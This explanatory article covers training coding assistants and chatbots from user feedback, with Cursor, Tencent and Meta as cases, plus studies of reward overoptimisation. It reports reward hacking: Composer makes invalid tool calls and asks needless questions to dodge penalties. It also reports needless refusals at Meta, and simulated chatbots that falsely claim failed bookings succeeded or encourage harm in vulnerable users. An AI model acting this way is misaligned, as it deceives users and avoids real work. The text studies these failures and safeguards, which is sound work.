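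The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. The new model would make 79, and users would accept about 25 and reject about 54, down from 75. On these figures, users got about as many useful suggestions as before and far fewer useless ones. Cursor reported these figures itself, as it did those for Composer below, and gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

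### Learning from the code that users keep

A rejection shows that the programmer didn't want a suggestion, but not what they wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that recovers this from the finished code. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it extracts the code that is now between the two. A language model cuts this code down to the length of a sensible suggestion, and the coding model is then trained to write the shortened code directly.

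Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this rate by suggesting less, but the share of users' code that came from the AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Results for outside users were similar. The team kept improving other parts of the system during those months, so training on the code users kept may not explain the whole rise.

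This system also had to learn when to suggest nothing, from examples in which the programmer added no code. Too many of these examples made the model suggest nothing too often, because that is an easy pattern to learn. With 50,000 training examples, one example without code for every ten with code worked best.

Some companies report both how often users accept suggested code and how much of it they keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that users accepted and kept 20% more characters.

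### Updating Composer every five hours

Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, a model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. These simulations can copy a programmer's computer quite well, but they can't copy the programmer as well. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, also said that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and try tricks there to get a better reward.

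To learn from real users, Cursor added a loop that could produce a new version about every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model.
4. The new version takes a set of offline tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers.
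5. If no score has dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are much smaller than Meta's 28%, but the measures show more directly whether the model completed the user's task.

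Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards, one of which was to make invalid tool calls. It has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose a good result gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets −1, and the model has an 80% chance of failing at a hard task. An attempt with valid calls gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, but an invalid call effectively gets 0 because the example is discarded. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

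The other problem was that Composer asked too many clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, such as when a user asks for a faster program without saying which part is slow. But the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Cursor doesn't describe the new formula.

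Both problems arose because the model received no penalty for avoiding the task. Tab deliberately gives a reward of 0 for showing nothing, since the programmer can keep typing, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug still needs the fix if the agent avoids the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be exposed, because users who need working code will object. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The argument works better for a broken tool call, which the user can see has achieved nothing, than for code with a hidden security flaw, which the user may keep. Cursor caught the excess questions by tracking how often the model made edits, so a developer can't rely on users' reactions alone to reveal a flaw in the reward.

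### Kept code compared with hearts

| Choice | Meta AI | Cursor Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hearts | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Reactions to the agent's work, including its edits |
| How it becomes a reward | A classifier predicts hearts | A fixed formula scores each reaction | Cursor converts reactions into rewards |
| Other rewards | Helpfulness and safety | An adjustment for suggestion size | Extra rewards for style and communication in simulated training |
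| Time for one update | 1–2 days of training | 1.5–2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Check before wider release | Offline scores and an A/B test | Not described | Offline tests |

Programmers have a reason to judge code carefully before keeping it, because they may have to repair a bad function later. This gives kept code a practical advantage over hearts, which users can press without consequences. Deletions can also reveal failures, since an edit that a programmer deletes within an hour probably had something wrong with it. A missing heart is almost meaningless, because 99.9% of messages don't get one, including most of the good ones.

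Detecting a given relative change also takes fewer observations when the reaction is more common. If half of all edits stay in place and the reported 2.28% is a relative rise, detecting it would take about 31,000 edits per version by the sample-size formula, compared with 1.7 million messages for Meta's 9.7% rise in hearts.

However, people also keep code they have not checked, or a quick workaround they mean to replace. Dong and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as models improve, because the code a programmer settles for may no longer be better than what the model could have written. Users of a general assistant often have nothing to keep, so its developer may have to rely on hearts, thumbs and follow-up messages.

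The choice of signal can greatly affect how often a model asks clarifying questions. Meta's model asked fewer follow-up questions after training, probably because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Composer asked too many because it could not be penalized for asking a question. Neither company wanted these changes, and users had not asked for them.

### The gains and risks of fast updates

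Because Cursor updates its model quickly, it can train on users' reactions to the current version. With older data, the training algorithm might keep reinforcing a behavior that no longer helps. A short cycle also lets developers correct a mistake quickly, as long as they know about it. A model trained on a fixed set of reactions keeps its faults until the next training run.

With a five-hour cycle, Composer could change 67 times in the two weeks that Meta's measure of retention can take, so nobody could tell which version had made a user leave. A fast loop therefore has to rely mostly on reactions that arrive within hours, which are the most likely to miss slow harms.

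Small losses could also accumulate. Suppose an update passes the offline tests if the score drops by less than half a point, because a drop that small might be noise. If every update lowered the score by nearly that much, the model could fall by about 16 points in a week without failing a test. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

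The offline tests are the last check before users receive a new version of Composer, and some of Cursor's tests look well suited to that role. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate tests of whether the model handles ambiguous requests well, avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question, and copes with interruptions. The test on ambiguous requests could catch some needless clarifying questions.

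The same report states that CursorBench completely avoids contamination from training data because its tasks come from private sessions, but this did not hold for a later model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an old copy of the company's codebase had accidentally entered the training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of its published results and said it had removed the data for future models. This was a new model trained with SpaceXAI rather than a five-hour update, but a similar leak in a live loop could let a worse version pass the check.

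Longer tasks will slow the feedback loop. Most people responded to Composer's edits within an hour, but an agent that works alone for half a day gets one reaction to the finished result. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a complete piece of work. It is also harder to learn from: Cursor reports that a single attempt by Composer 2.5 can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is unclear from a reward at the end which steps deserved it. For that model, Cursor added written feedback on particular points in the attempt.

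## How repeated feedback distorts the objective, and what limits it

Over many rounds of a feedback loop, a small fault in the feedback can grow. This can happen in four ways, which often occur together but need different remedies:

| What goes wrong | Example with a programming assistant |
|---|---|
| Training pushes an imperfect score too far | The score slightly favours long answers, so the assistant ends up writing essays |
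| The model learns from failures that users approved | A student gives thanks for a function that crashes, and the assistant learns to write more like it |
| The model changes who or what supplies the next data | Experts leave, so later ratings come mostly from beginners |
| The model influences users to rate it better | It persuades students that they don't need to test their code |

### Optimising an imperfect score too far

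According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with reward models. Human votes would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, and then scored the results with the large one.

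The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and let the copy pick its favourite. As n grew, the true reward of the chosen answer rose and then fell. It followed the curve

true reward = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the copy. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

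| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), which also has a peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it was trained on, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the copy's scores can't explain the fall. If the error varies as much as the true reward does, about half of any gain in the score is real, so the copy overestimates the gain but the true reward still rises.

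Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward reached at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

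More data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, extra optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. By this formula, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

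Their experiments covered that range, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. For the smallest reward model they trained, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the square root. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted stored answers, so they did not test a language model that changes during training.

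Developers can also collect new preferences and train a new reward model in each round. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the true reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with small models and simulated labels. Heavy optimisation pushed the true score below zero in the first round but not in the fourth. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

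The best results came from training each reward model on data from all rounds so far and restarting the language model from its original version. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, models that had already over-optimised were hard to repair.

### Meta's version 12

Meta used a similar cycle for its AI characters, a real product. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. In each cycle, the team collected conversations with the current version, had annotators compare replies, trained new reward models and used them to train the next version. The team then tested that version offline and in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

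The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions after the launch improved both, and the exception was version 12:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
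| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

In offline evaluation on user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while the rate for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors, the rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model in situations where its scores were unreliable.

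Version 12 also used far more emojis, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce them. Emojis alone probably don't explain the failure, because their use had also jumped in version 11, which did very well.

The team then decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, though another passage of the paper puts the limit at 70%. They also decided to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. The next three versions improved engagement again. The evidence for the exact limit is thin, because it rests on one failure and three later successes, and the emoji changes came at the same time. A much better version could also win 70% of comparisons, so the gap between the two kinds of traffic was probably the more useful warning.

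The reward models also had trouble with newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 was tested on the October batch, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Type of comparison | Trained up to September | Trained up to October |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in stored conversations | 57% | 72% |
| Replies in annotators' own live chats | 50% | 64% |

The same thing happened in December, when the November model scored 62% and 55%, and a model trained on the new batch scored 74% and 67%. Each time, the reward model guiding the next version poorly predicted annotators' preferences on the next batch.

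Because of version 12's failure and the four biases in user reactions, Meta used predicted thumbs-up and continued chats only to rank candidate replies for training, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. Ranking limits the damage a bad score can do. If the model writes ten replies, ranking can select the most flattering one, but it can't keep pushing the model towards more extreme flattery within the same round.

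### Learning from failures that users approved

Training on perfect predictions of users' approval will still reinforce failures if users approve of them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied how such mistakes accumulate in small Qwen3 models across 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In most of these lives, a model attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted. A judge then decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight.

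The first experiment compared five conditions over 14 days. The scores are out of 100, on shopping tasks that the model never trained on:

| Judge | Information used | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Its own steps, its purchase and the reaction | 23 |
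| No learning | – | 14 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. In the year-long runs, the self-judging models that also saw the user's words peaked at a score of about 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while the model trained on true outcomes ended at 61. Part of this gap may exist because the self-judging models also trained on second attempts at failed tasks, which the true-outcome models did not get.

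Almost all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. Before training, the models bought something in 19% of test tasks. After 14 days of training on true outcomes, they bought something in 99%, but the quality of what they bought hardly changed. Models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. More varied skills might not disappear so suddenly.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a small model that read the user's request and reaction and never changed during a life. Its second version was used with simulated users who behaved more like people. When some of them gave up politely, the judge classified messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as success. Three of the five lives collapsed on the first day after training on one to three of these mislabeled failures.

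The third version first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict, and ignored it if not. On recorded reactions, it wrongly counted 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five lives scored 53–60 after 14 days, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite farewell.

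The four successful lives then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Having too few lessons may have caused the decline, but some earlier lives had held their gains for 14 days with even fewer. Testing a true-outcome judge limited to two lessons a day would help show whether it did.

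Across 97 of the 14-day lives, the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. It also weakens to −0.61 without the true-outcome lives, which had no failed lessons and high scores.

The first night is a fairer comparison because all the models started at about the same level. In 20 lives with the separate judge, seven models learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the remaining one never accepted any lessons.

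The judge could interpret a reaction correctly and still choose a bad lesson. In a customer-service test called τ²-bench, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but couldn't see the database where it was supposed to make the changes. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not completed the task. In 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on all test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. This result comes from only three lives, but the drop was large.

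Repeated learning can work better when the feedback doesn't depend on what a user noticed. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on the text that simple games return, such as a message that the player has hit a wall or fallen into a hole. The models kept improving over successive rounds without a reward model or user ratings. A booking system could give similar feedback by confirming whether the flights were cancelled.

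### Changing where the next data comes from

Correct training examples can also distort a model if they come from an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In the customer-service test, Kongsilp also trained models on conversations that had truly succeeded. About three quarters of these were about airlines, even though there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise, because the small models were better at airline tasks. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks and fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks, though the retail drop could be chance. Its success rate on telecoms tasks, which it never practised, fell much further, from 32% to 10%.

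At Meta, the developers' own selection rule skewed the data. The team wanted to train on conversations that the chatbot handled badly, so it picked those with low average reward-model scores. But longer conversations tended to score lower whatever the quality of the replies, so the rule over-represented role-play and romantic chats by a factor of four. Nie and colleagues switched to picking conversations for which the chatbot's possible replies varied most in score, and limited each character to 3% of the sample.

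A model can pick up its predecessor's habits, such as overusing emojis, from stored conversations. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so emojis could not increase the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans up such patterns before training.

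Using only old conversations would avoid some of this distortion but lose the gains from training on recent ones. When Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on either recent or older conversations, the recent ones led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

The mix of users can change too, and a measure such as depth may hide it. Suppose 50 users send ten messages a week and 50 send two, an average of six. If 25 of the light users leave, the average among active users rises to 7.3, although nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall, so it helps to measure both. Ratings would also come mostly from heavy users, so the next version would learn mainly from their preferences.

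### Influencing users to give better ratings

A model can also earn better ratings by changing what users believe or do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because trying to manipulate real ones would have been unethical. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on the simulated users' positive and negative ratings.

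In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows influence clearly because the advice changed users' behaviour, which then raised the rating.

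In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, so that the failure wouldn't matter.

The harm can be limited to a few people. In simulated therapy conversations, some users wanted encouragement to do things such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose careful advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the results are:

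| How the chatbot replies | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Careful advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 80.2% |

The highest rating goes to the chatbot that targets vulnerable users. An A/B test large enough to detect the difference would report an improvement.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved scores on public safety benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this led the chatbot to stop giving false confirmations and discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

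The simulated conversations had only one or two exchanges, and newer models may respond differently to this training. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real annotators taught models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. This result supports the general concern but doesn't show how often a product would learn to target vulnerable users.

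### Whether engagement is the right objective

Meta did not question the aim of raising engagement in any of its responses to version 12. There is a reasonable case for that aim, since the characters are mainly for entertainment and people who keep coming back probably enjoy them. Some aspects of quality also improved while Meta pursued it. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

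Other abilities got worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult maths benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on, and 66.6% on a coding benchmark, compared with 86.0%. These declines may be acceptable in an entertaining character, but a general assistant trained in the same way could become less useful even as its popularity grew.

Engagement also rises for reasons that have little to do with conversation quality. Adding image generation raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting characters send pictures without being asked contributed to a further 2.1% rise in the next version. Nie and colleagues say the product's growth was not entirely due to better models.

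The more serious objection is that people may use a chatbot heavily without being better off, as the month-long study of daily ChatGPT users suggested. A developer could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the time they spent was worthwhile, and analyze the heaviest users' answers separately. This would be slower, and some people might not answer honestly, but activity data can't show whether users found their time worthwhile.

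### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it can limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards | Errors that only one reward makes | More data, more models and weights to adjust |
| Separate held-out data | Overfitting to familiar conversations | New annotation for every round |
| Limits on optimisation | Exploiting a reward model's errors | Some real improvement lost |
| A frozen judge | A model lowering its own standards | The judge goes out of date |
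| Abstaining on unclear reactions | Mistaking politeness for approval | Far fewer training examples |
| Behaviour tests that can block release | Known harms, even those users like | Delays and over-cautious models |

The evidence for adding rewards together is weak. Meta's chatbot learned to say needless farewells despite separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI believes an added reward helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models from several rounds was little better than using the latest one. Combining larger reward models worked better, but running them all during training takes more memory. Keeping the scores separate may be more useful, since an average would have hidden the gap between version 12's two win rates.

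Meta kept its evaluation conversations separate from its training conversations, and version 12 still scored 70.7% on user traffic. New conversations don't help much if the reward model makes the same mistakes on them, so a developer also needs a different judge, such as people who compare the replies without seeing the reward model's scores. The poor accuracy on newer batches suggests that these comparisons have to be recent, so the developer would have to keep paying for new ones.

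Gao and colleagues' experiments give strong evidence that the true reward can peak and then fall as optimisation continues. A developer with real users can't observe the true reward, so only new human judgements or a live test can show where it peaks. A KL limit keeps a model close to its starting point, which also preserves any neglect of minority tastes already there.

Meta's limit also applies to each version separately. If eight versions in a row each beat the one before in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the last would beat the original 96% of the time. This is another reason to keep comparing new versions with a fixed older one.

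**A frozen judge.** Kongsilp's first separate judge classified 82.6% of a fixed set of reactions correctly on the first day and 82.8% two weeks later, so the model being trained had not corrupted it. But a fixed judge goes out of date. Wolf and colleagues' results favour keeping the judge fixed during each round, then replacing it before the next with one trained on all the data so far.

Kongsilp's third judge, which abstained on unclear reactions, made far fewer dangerous mistakes than the second, but it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second. It learned from just 10–13% of the model's successful attempts. The drop in dangerous mistakes may be smaller with other users, because Kongsilp designed the third judge after seeing how the second had failed, and its instructions included an example very close to one of those failures.

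Abstaining doesn't help when a user is sincerely mistaken, as the customers in the booking test were. Kongsilp recommends learning from a verdict only when the user could check the result. Otherwise, the developer needs an independent check, such as looking in the database or running the code.

Behaviour tests that can block a model's release can miss manipulation, even when they test for a closely related harm. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in models that had learned to manipulate. A language model that read replies from the training situations could recognise open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler manipulation. Outside testers would have more trouble catching even the obvious cases, because they usually don't know which situations the model was trained on.

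Meta requires every new version to pass automatic safety checks and a review by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Such requirements can make developers too cautious. Versions 5 and 6, which came before the public launch, needlessly refused more than 30% of requests in one internal test, and the team corrected this in later versions.

The most useful tests are probably specific to the product. For a booking assistant, a tester could make the booking tool fail and check whether the assistant reports the error, claims the booking succeeded or starts arguing against the trip. The tester should repeat this with users who seem trusting and users who seem sceptical, because an average over all users might not reveal that a model deceives only the trusting ones.
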